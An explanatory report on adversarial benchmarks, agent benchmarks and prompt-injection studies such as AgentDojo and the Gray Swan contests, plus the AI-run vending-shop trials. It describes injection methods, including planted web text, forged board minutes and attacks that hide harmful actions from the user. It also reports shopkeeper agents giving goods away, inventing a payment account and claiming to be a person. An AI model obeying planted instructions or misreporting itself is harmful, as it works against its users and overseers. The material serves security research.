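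The final RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds and on the older datasets, got 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets, where guessing gives 33%. The same model got about 91% on MNLI, slightly better than RoBERTa's published score without the new data. In a control experiment, Nie and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary training items with an equal number of adversarial ones, and scores on the ordinary tests mostly held or rose a little. The adversarial items were therefore useful training data even for the older benchmarks.

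Some of the remaining score didn't come from reading the passage. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the writers' statements still got 46.3% and 42.8% on the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the items were, and point to the model's good results on other tests. This result also makes a gap of a few points between two models on these rounds weak evidence that one understands more.

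### Dynabench

Many of the same researchers then turned the procedure into a public website. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where anyone with a browser could type an item, immediately see a current model's answer, and record why the model might have failed. Other people checked the items that fooled the model. After each round, researchers could train a stronger model to replace the old one. Kiela and colleagues argued that the average case is much less interesting than the worst case, which systems have to handle in critical uses.

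| Task | Rounds | Items | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment (is a text positive, negative or neutral?) | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The error rates are only a rough guide. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing them between tasks, because the models and interfaces differed. Also, most of the items in the first row are from Adversarial NLI, for which Nie and colleagues reported an overall rate of 9.5%, so the two teams must have counted differently.

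To test how to get more natural items, the sentiment team had some writers start from a blank page and others edit a sentence from a real review until the model misjudged it. The edited sentences were more varied. The hate speech team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. In later rounds, the analysts also made minimal edits to about half the items, turning hateful text into harmless text or the reverse, which makes it harder for a model to rely on single words.

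### Different errors or fewer errors

Bowman and Dahl agreed that the standard benchmarks were broken, but thought that selecting questions that a model gets wrong was the wrong way to fix them. Suppose that models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, with no errors in common. A test made only of A's errors gives A zero and B full marks, though both are equally accurate on the full set. A researcher can therefore score higher on such a test with a model that is "different without being better", in Bowman and Dahl's phrase.

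The Adversarial NLI results show a mild case of this. RoBERTa beat BERT by about five points on MNLI, but by less than one point on the second and third rounds, where writers had tried to fool RoBERTa. XLNet, which no writer had tried to fool, was slightly worse than RoBERTa on MNLI but better on both of those rounds. Nie and colleagues concluded from this pattern that the three models have different weaknesses.

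Keeping only the items a model fails also removes items that test what it already does well. If the current model handles negation, few items about negation will remain, and the test may not detect that a later model has lost the ability. Bowman and Dahl were also concerned about unclear labels, and cite a finding that about 20% of items in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. They ask, for example, whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some people, including officials, have said yes. People paid to write items on which a model disagrees with the label have a reason to look for ambiguous cases like this, and only the checkers can keep them out of the dataset. The checking in Adversarial NLI seems to have worked fairly well, since an expert found only 3% to 4% of the sampled items ambiguous or debatable.

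They preferred larger, more varied and better-checked test sets whose items aren't chosen to fool a particular model. They also suggested occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid items that fool each system. Each model would have its own attackers, so none would be scored on items chosen because they fooled a different model.

Kiela and colleagues answered several of these points. Writers can work against several models with different designs at once, as in the fourth inference round, so that a test doesn't depend on one model. Researchers should also test on all earlier rounds and on good static benchmarks, so that older abilities are still measured. Kiela and colleagues accepted that adversarial items can be unnatural and that training on them alone can hurt performance. Bartolo and others had found this for question answering, but models trained on both adversarial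 and ordinary items kept their scores on ordinary ones. Kiela and colleagues conceded the point about fairness to future models, which no writer has yet faced, and could only hope that a mixed group of current models is close enough. They also accepted that adversarial items cost more, but bet that a longer useful life would make up for it.

### Three rounds, and perhaps no further

Kiela and colleagues expected annotators to eventually find and fix any bias in the models, as long as earlier rounds stayed in use. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) showed mathematically that this need not happen.

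The analysis makes generous assumptions about the process. It assumes that there is a fixed collection of all the items anyone cares about, and that some model of the type being trained could get every one right. In each round, the builders produce a model whose error rate on the current data is at most $\epsilon$. The annotators then find all of that model's errors in the full collection, and the organisers mix them into the data for the next round. At the end, the models from all the rounds vote on each item.

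If $\epsilon$ is 1% and the first round's data represent the whole collection fairly, the first model gets at most 1% of all items wrong. Those errors make up half of the second round's data, and the second model can get only 1% of that data wrong, so it repeats at most 2% of the first model's errors. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 0.02% of all items. The same arithmetic gives at most 0.03% and 0.06% for the other two pairs. The vote fails only when at least two of the three models are wrong, so its error rate is at most 0.11%, about a ninth of the bound for a single round.

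In general, three rounds bring the error down to the order of $\epsilon^2$. But for rich enough types of model, Shirali and colleagues prove that there are cases in which

$$\text{error after any number of rounds} \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{8}$$

The loop can stall because each new batch of errors reduces the share of the older ones. A later model can then meet its 1% target while getting many of the old items wrong again.

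Bad labels make this worse. If a small share of items, but one larger than $\epsilon$, have random labels, no model can learn those labels, so annotators keep returning the same items as errors. Shirali and colleagues prove that for a number of rounds such items make up a substantial part of the data, however rare they are in the full collection. This result formalizes Bowman and Dahl's worry about burritos. A more elaborate design lowers the error to the order of $\epsilon^3$, but it needs nine rounds of annotation, run as three loops of three, with the errors of each loop fed into the next.

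The theorem shows that a loop can stall, but not that real loops usually do. Shirali and colleagues therefore simulated the process 100 times on small CIFAR-10 images and 50 times on sentence pairs, replacing the human writers with a rule that gave misclassified items extra weight. The error levelled off above zero, though a perfect score was possible. Wallace and others (2022) ran a real loop for 20 rounds on a small set of passages. Their models made about a quarter fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data, so a long loop can be worth running even if the error never reaches zero.

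The theorem is also about training, specifically whether the loop keeps producing models with lower average error on a fixed collection. After the loop stops improving the models, it can still show how many attempts a person needs to fool one, which a buyer worried about attackers would want to know.

### The loop stops and the test sets stay

ImageNet entrants sent in labels and kept their programs, so the organisers could not run those programs on new images. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a companion system to Dynabench, dealt with this obstacle by having researchers upload their models. The platform could then run the models on new items and measure speed, memory use and robustness as well as accuracy. Ma and colleagues note that leaderboards had traditionally left out such measures.

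Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. MLCommons reported at the time that the platform had over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 items. By 2023, according to Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*, Dynabench was also hosting leaderboards for DataPerf, a set of contests about choosing and cleaning data. MLCommons has since merged the two projects into one working group on data quality, which still lists adversarial data collection among its methods.

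Adversarial NLI became a static benchmark. Nie and colleagues had described it as a moving target to which they could always add another round, but researchers kept testing on the first three. In 2020 the language model GPT-3, given a few examples, scored barely above chance on them. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that even the largest models it tested, including one with 405 billion parameters, scored no higher than 70%, though they did much better on older inference sets. Those models are now two years old, so the result is a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 would score. It does suggest that the items stayed difficult for longer than GLUE's, as their makers had hoped. But the items were chosen to fool BERT and RoBERTa, not the models of 2024, much as the 1999 DARPA data recorded attacks designed around the detectors of 1998.

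Language models can now write and check adversarial examples in place of people. In *VAULT* (2025), one model writes statements meant to fool a classifier, and the system keeps only those whose labels three other models all accept. This makes new rounds of data collection much easier to run, but the checking models may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statements.

### What the writers were paid for

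Nie and colleagues compare their writers to "white hat" hackers, who break into systems to help the owners, but the comparison is loose. Unlike an attacker, who wants a particular error, a writer earned the bonus for any confirmed error and had no use for it afterwards. Suppose a hotel owner adds a false sentence to the hotel's website so that a program answering travellers' questions will say the beach is five minutes away. The owner needs that specific answer and would be happy to mislead human readers too. Jia and Liang's checkers would have rejected the sentence because it contradicts the truth.

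So a model could do well on all these tests and still repeat the hotel's claim. It could also resist an attack without understanding the text, as Jia and Liang's retrained program did by learning to ignore the last sentence. Jia and Liang used an adversary to measure understanding, and mentioned resistance to attack as a separate goal for tasks such as spam detection.

SQuAD and GLUE lacked both kinds of test, but the evidence here is mostly about understanding. The HANS sentences are plain English that anyone might type without meaning harm, and BERT still got them wrong. The high scores were therefore misleading even for harmless input, whereas ImageNet scores were a fair guide to which networks were better at recognising ordinary photographs. Researchers used an adversary to get harder questions and a more accurate measure of reading, and Bowman and Dahl could reasonably reply that there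 were other ways to get both. None of the papers on these test sets includes a threat model for someone who would gain from a wrong answer.

Hate speech is the one Dynabench task with obvious attackers, since people who post abuse want it to get past the filter. The analysts also wrote posts to fool the model, but these included harmless posts that it would wrongly flag, which abusers have no reason to write. After four rounds, the retrained model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate, fixed set of diagnostic posts. A high score on a fixed set doesn't show how well the filter would work against someone who rewords a blocked post and tries again.

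## AI agents: task suites without hostile content

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a booking system. It reads the task, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step, repeating this until it stops. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user. If any of that text misleads the agent, it may make a payment or delete a file, whereas a program that only answers questions would give a wrong answer.

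### How GAIA, tau-bench and OSWorld keep score

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one short answer, and a program checks whether the agent's answer matches it. tau-bench simulates a customer service desk. One language model plays a customer who wants, say, to change a flight, while the agent under test looks up and alters bookings. The scoring program then compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. OSWorld gives the agent a virtual desktop computer with ordinary programs, and a script for each task checks the resulting file or setting.

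All three report the share of tasks completed, which is an average-case score. tau-bench adds a stricter measure, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, that chance is $p^k$, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes all eight of eight attempts only 43% of the time. This measure would be useful to an airline, but it only covers how consistently the agent performs when nobody interferes.

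The suites are designed as if nobody had made the web pages, databases or files to mislead the agent. The customers in tau-bench are a partial exception, since some press for things the airline's policy forbids. But the model playing the customer follows a script and doesn't search for weaknesses in a particular agent. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the agent benchmarks of the time and found no explicit attacks.

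Agents do much worse on such tasks when an attacker interferes. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added misleading pop-up windows to tasks from OSWorld and a similar suite. A person would have recognised the pop-ups and closed them. The agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average, and their task success fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not help.

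Newer suites have become messier without adding hostile content. In *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 200 tasks from real users' sessions on a commercial agent platform. They introduced natural perturbations (missing software, failed connections, and distracting or corrupted files) because they thought existing benchmarks were cleaner than real work. Reviewers also checked the tasks and files for malicious or unsafe operations, and removed or corrected any task that had them. That is a sensible precaution when publishing other people's files, but it leaves out hostile content that agents may meet in real use.

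### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the planting of text in material that an AI system reads, to make the system follow the planter's instructions. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a pancake recipe from a cooking blog. At the bottom of the page, the blog's owner has added a line asking AI assistants to end every summary with "best served with marmalade". If the agent complies, the owner has steered it without the user's knowledge.

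The blogger's instruction works because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stretch of text. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, but as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, the models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The blogger wants the agent to obey, whereas the hotel owner who lied about the beach wanted a program to repeat something false. Everything else on the blogger's page may be true.

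The harm that hostile content can do depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can only write summaries, the worst outcome is a bad summary, but if it can also use a bank account, the same content could cost the user money.

### AgentDojo's tasks and its three measures

AgentDojo tests agents both with and without planted text. It has four simulated environments. For each one, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote ordinary user tasks and a separate list of attacker goals, then paired every task with every goal to get the security cases:

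| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Workplace chat and web pages | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one travel case, the user wants to book the cheapest of London's top-rated hotels, and the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The attacker's text is in material the agent has to read to do the user's task. Afterwards, one program checks whether the agent did the user's task, and another checks whether it did the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

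They call success at the user's task "utility" and report three figures:

$$\text{benign utility} = \frac{\text{tasks solved with no attack}}{97}$$

$$\text{utility under attack} = \frac{\text{cases where the agent solves the task and does nothing for the attacker}}{629}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the attacker's goal is met}}{629}$$

The last two need not add up to 1. An agent that gets confused and stops halfway helps neither the user nor the attacker.

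GPT-4o, one of the best models of mid-2024, solved 69% of the tasks without an attack and 50% under attack. The most effective wording of the attack presented the attacker's goal as an important message to deal with first, and it succeeded in 47.7% of cases. The rate fell to about 23% when the message addressed the model or the user by the wrong name. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried four wordings on each case and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked, which raised the success rate by about 10 points. Jia and Liang scored reading programs in much the same way.

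The rates also varied widely between environments. Attacks in the workplace chat succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned. No attack succeeded for one travel goal, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal details to the attacker. The agent often did only one of the two, and the scoring program counted those cases as failed attacks even though either action alone could harm the user.

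The three figures are most useful for judging defences. One defence scanned everything the tools returned and stopped the agent if it detected an injection. It reduced the attack success rate to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that GPT-4o's benign utility fell from 69.0% to 41.5%, according to *The Price of Safety* (2026). Another defence made the model choose its tools before it read anything an attacker could have written, so an agent that had chosen only to read email could not then send any. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, but it can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of the cases.

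A defence that stops these attacks may fail against others, so Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to let other people add more. They hoped that researchers would tailor some of the new attacks to each defence.

### The Gray Swan competition of 2025

AgentDojo first tested every model with the same few general-purpose attack messages. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a contest in which people devised the attacks, with $171,800 in prizes. The contest's sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

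*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people to make 22 models break their rules, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, the agent was a shopping assistant that knew its user was 14, and the attacker had to get it to buy something the user was too young to own. The website hid the models' names, but participants saw each reply immediately and could change their approach, so they were adaptive attackers.

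About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants repeatedly broke every model on every kind of behaviour they targeted. The success rate was 12.7% overall, 27.1% for text planted in material the agent read, and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. These rates divide successes by user sessions. Dividing by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, so readers comparing attack success rates from two papers need to check how each was calculated.

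The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models, including two that had not been in the competition, did so in nearly all scenarios. These rates are high partly because each attack had already worked on some model. They indicate fairly well what happens when attackers share successful attacks, but not how a beginner's first attempt would go.

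### Were more capable models harder to attack?

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models on AgentDojo tended to be easier to attack, because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried. Shahriar and colleagues describe a similar result from WASP, a test of web agents. Simple planted text diverted the agents in up to 86% of cases, but they finished the attacker's task in at most 17%. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". It protects users only until models become capable enough to finish the attacker's task.

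In the 2025 competition, more capable models were somewhat more resistant to attack on average, but there were many exceptions. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar scores on capability tests but very different attack success rates.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition that Gray Swan ran in late 2025. This time attackers could use only planted text. In most scenarios they had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

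Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so models with better scores tended to have slightly fewer successful attacks against them. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

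The pattern was clearer among models from the same company. Among Anthropic's three models, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the most capable, 1.0% against the next and 1.3% against the least capable. When the organisers replayed a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. A buyer therefore can't infer resistance to attack from a high GAIA score, though a company's newest model is often safer than its previous one.

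### What the 2026 figures measure

Participants made roughly 12,000 attempts to break Claude Opus 4.5. Only 0.5% succeeded, but these successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios. For all the models, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so attackers were not running out of ideas by the end. They had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack, such as seeing the whole conversation before planting the text and knowing exactly which action to aim for. But each attacker could plant only one piece of text and could not follow it up. Attackers also did not put equal effort into every model.

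Other tests from 2026 give much higher rates. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested shopping agents on StakeBench, a simulated online shop where the attacker can write only what a reviewer or seller could write. They combined two agent programs with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and planted text succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination. The models and tasks differed from those in the competition, but much of the gap probably comes from which attacks were counted. The competition counted every attempt, however clumsy, while the StakeBench team wrote its attacks in advance, tested them on other models and discarded many. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate similarly rose from 8.5% to 45% when Dziemian and colleagues measured it on attacks that had already worked instead of on all attempts.

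An attack success rate of zero can also mislead. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a safety check replaces most requests for the user's permission. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic tested it with 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each ten times, and none of the attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this agent, and it worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. He set up a website that gave the agent no harmful instructions but led it, through a series of reasonable steps, to run one of his files.

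The firm's result was still informative. Even if all 720 runs had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, which is low. But that limit applies only to attacks like the 72 the firm tried, and Rehberger used a different kind.

Gray Swan deals with ageing attacks by continuing to hold competitions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, and Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and current models in each. The competition is therefore a dynamic benchmark in which people can win money by beating the latest systems.

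### Reliability without attackers, security without tasks

Researchers have developed many attacks on AI agents, but capability suites mostly leave them out. To test attacks, researchers often build a separate benchmark in an existing suite's environment, which leaves the original suite's scores unchanged. OS-Harm adds 150 safety tasks to OSWorld's virtual desktop, some with prompt injections, and StakeBench uses the online shop from WebArena, an older suite.

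Even work on how agents cope with bad conditions can leave attackers out. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on 26 tau-bench tasks. (They dropped 24 other tau-bench tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors.) They measured whether agents behave consistently, cope with changed conditions, know when they are likely to fail and avoid serious harm. Their measure of robustness is a ratio:

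$$\text{robustness} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under perturbation}}{\text{baseline accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% under perturbation scores 0.9, the ratio of the two rates. The perturbations were tool failures, changes to the format of data and tools, and rewordings of the user's request. Most models scored close to 1 on the first two. Scores were lower for rewordings and varied widely between models. The main finding was that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability, with moderate improvement on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA.

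Rabanser and colleagues include prompt injection in a broader account of robustness, but they exclude attacks from their own measurements. The ratio could also be calculated with an attacker present, and GPT-4o's AgentDojo results give $50/69$, or about 0.72. But it would measure only the harm to the user's task. An agent that booked the right hotel and also leaked the user's address could still look robust if the test checked only the booking.

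Papers on attacks often have the opposite gap and leave out how well the agent does its ordinary work. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers on agents and security, 86 of which dealt with threats to agents. Of those 86, 66 reported an attack success rate or a similar measure as their main result. Only 19 of the 66 also reported how well the agent did its ordinary work under the same attack. The other 47 may show that an attack works, but they don't show whether the agent carried on with the user's task or abandoned it.

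Benchmarks have a similar gap. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, classified 40 benchmarks, covering prompt injection along with other risks such as harmful requests from users:

| What the benchmark reports | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Safety only | 24 |
| Safety and task performance, separately | 12 |
| One score that combines the two | 3 |
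| Safety, with a test for refusing harmless requests | 1 |

A benchmark in the first row can't distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses to do anything. The safety benchmarks also rank models differently. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of them and compared the rankings with a statistic that is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for none. It was 0.10, which is no better than chance. Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks cover different risks, but it makes a good result on one weak evidence about the others.

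Developers publish both kinds of result, though usually in different places. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has separate headings for performance and safety. The contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, shows that the longer document on the same models has a section on prompt injection in a chapter on agentic safety.

### Separate tests for developers, paired figures for buyers

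Testing capability and resistance to attack separately helps developers find faults in agents, as it does in face recognition. If an agent completes half the tasks in a suite that mixes ordinary work with prompt injections, its developers can't tell whether to work on its planning or on its resistance to planted text. They also learn little about either from an attack on a task that the agent couldn't do anyway.

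A combined score can also hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would have a high average score, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score.

But these arguments only count against blending the results into one number. They don't justify measuring ability on one system and security on another. A buyer chooses a complete product, including its defences, and a defence can change both ability and security. *CT0* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, using 32 tasks and two fixed attacks. With no guard, attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked runs, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when there was no attack. One guard model cut the attackers' successes to 4, but the agent then completed only 13 tasks when there was no attack. A second guard model cut them to 2, and the agent completed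 22. A simple filter for fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent then completed its task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, down from 42 with no guard.

A buyer would choose the filter after seeing only the attack success rates, or no guard after seeing only the ordinary task scores. A buyer who saw both would clearly choose the second guard, at least against those two attacks.

The figures should also come from the same runs where possible. Suppose an agent completes 50% of its tasks under attack in one report, and attackers succeed 50% of the time in another. The share of runs in which the agent completes the task and the attack fails could then be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how often the task and the attack succeed in the same run. They often did on StakeBench, where attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of all runs but left the user's own task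 largely intact. A shopper who checked that the order had arrived would often have noticed nothing wrong.

Using the same setup matters too, because small details can change the scores. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed tools in three benchmarks without changing the attacks or the scoring rules. In one benchmark, replacing dangerous-sounding names with neutral ones raised the attack success rate by 12 to 13 points. On AgentDojo, giving an ordinary tool a dangerous-sounding name and description changed the attack success rate by only half a point, but the agent's completion rate on tasks that needed the tool fell by 5 points. If one laboratory measures security and another measures ability, the effects of such details could be larger than the difference between two products.

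Some recent tests do collect both figures. *AgentSecBench* (2026) pairs every attacked case with a harmless version, so that an agent can't score well by refusing everything. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) proposes also measuring task completion during attacks, to distinguish defences that block an attack from those that stop the agent from working. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends the same three measures as AgentDojo and criticises InjecAgent, another widely used benchmark, for not measuring utility.

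A firm can reasonably choose an agent by task score alone, without the second figure, if the agent reads only spreadsheets written by staff the firm trusts. Few of the uses that these suites imitate limit the agent to trusted text. Customers write to a service desk, strangers send email, and anyone can put up a web page.

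## An AI shopkeeper: simulated trade and real customers

AI agents have run a small shop both in a simulation and for real customers. The simulation is Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs released in February 2025. The real shops were a refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office and, later, a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Simulated customers could only buy or not buy, but real ones could also talk to the shopkeeper, and many used the chance to get things for free.

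### The simulated shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether a language model can keep doing a simple job sensibly for months. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for a vending machine with twelve slots, and goes bankrupt if it can't pay for ten days in a row. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders stock by email. The language model GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about the real companies. A second agent does the simulated physical tasks, such as filling the machine and collecting cash.

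A formula takes the place of the customers. For each product, GPT-4o picks a normal level of daily sales $B$, a reference price $p_0$ and an elasticity $e$, which measures how strongly sales react to price. If the agent charges $p$, then roughly

$$\text{daily sales} = B \times f\!\left(e, \frac{p - p_0}{p_0}\right) \times D \times W \times V + \text{noise}$$

where $D$ depends on the weekday and month, $W$ on the weather and $V$ on the variety of products. With an elasticity of −2, for example, charging 10% over the reference price costs the shop about 20% of its sales. Nobody in this formula asks for a discount or lies.

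The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and one person tried the task once:

| Shopkeeper | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 |
| Person | $844.05 | $844.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 |

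The bad runs failed without any attackers or dishonest customers. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock goods that had not arrived yet, decided the business had failed, and announced that it was closing. When the $2 charges continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson were testing for this kind of breakdown.

### Discounts and tungsten cubes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the office shop for about a month in early 2025 under the name Claudius. Staff messaged it on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

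The staff immediately tried to make it misbehave. Claudius refused to sell sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but employees easily talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, which others then used to get their own prices cut. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed with the point and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

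The AI shopkeeper also made many mistakes that nobody had encouraged. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it said it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff fridge next to it. Overnight on March 31, it began claiming to be a person, and the next morning it offered to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

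In the first trial, the shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others joined in. But Claudius had quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, so sincere requests would have led to the same loss. The failure therefore looks more like bad shopkeeping than successful manipulation.

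### The second phase

Anthropic then moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. The company added no new defences against manipulation. Its second report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of this to a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

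Claudius also got a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Seymour.

Some of the improvement came because customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals and moved on to other tricks. During a staff vote on a name for the manager, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After more confusion, it announced that an employee named Mihir was now the chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. Other customers tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

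Some bad decisions in this phase involved no deceit. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

### Seventy journalists

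By August 2025 there were seven of these machines, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*. Anthropic wanted testers it didn't control, and in mid-November it lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked it, described the trial in an article that To Vima republished. The agent started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

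The first version used Sonnet 3.7, like the original office shop. It kept to its rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Stern then let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a one-day free-for-all. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then cited a company rule he had invented and told it to stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved a PlayStation 5 "for marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. Stern later returned the PlayStation.

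After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash. For a while, the two agents refused price cuts and special requests. Long then returned with a forged document stating that the business existed partly to bring fun to the newsroom, and with fake minutes of a board meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and all profit-making. The agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again.

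These two rounds are the closest to a controlled comparison in any of the live trials, because the newsroom stayed the same. But the model and the management both changed between rounds, and the attackers had a week of practice by the second. The second version may well have been harder to fool, since it collapsed only after attackers used forged papers, but one collapse per version is too little evidence to tell.

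Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions as its working memory filled with conversation. If so, the giveaways were partly an ordinary failure that the journalists had set off. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between full memory and breakdowns in their simulation, but they had tested other models, and nobody was arguing with those models. In its December report, Anthropic put more weight on training, which had made the models behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Claudius also had fewer safeguards than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells.

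### Cheating suppliers and rival machines

In 2025, Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2*, a new version of the simulation that drew on the company's experience with real machines. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent with absurd prices or bait-and-switch tactics, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. Runs last a simulated year, and the score is the agent's final bank balance. In a companion test called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade with one another or start price wars.

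| Behaviour | Happened in the live trials | Part of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier overcharges or switches the goods | Not reported | Since Vending-Bench 2 |
| Customer demands a refund | Yes | Since Vending-Bench 2 |
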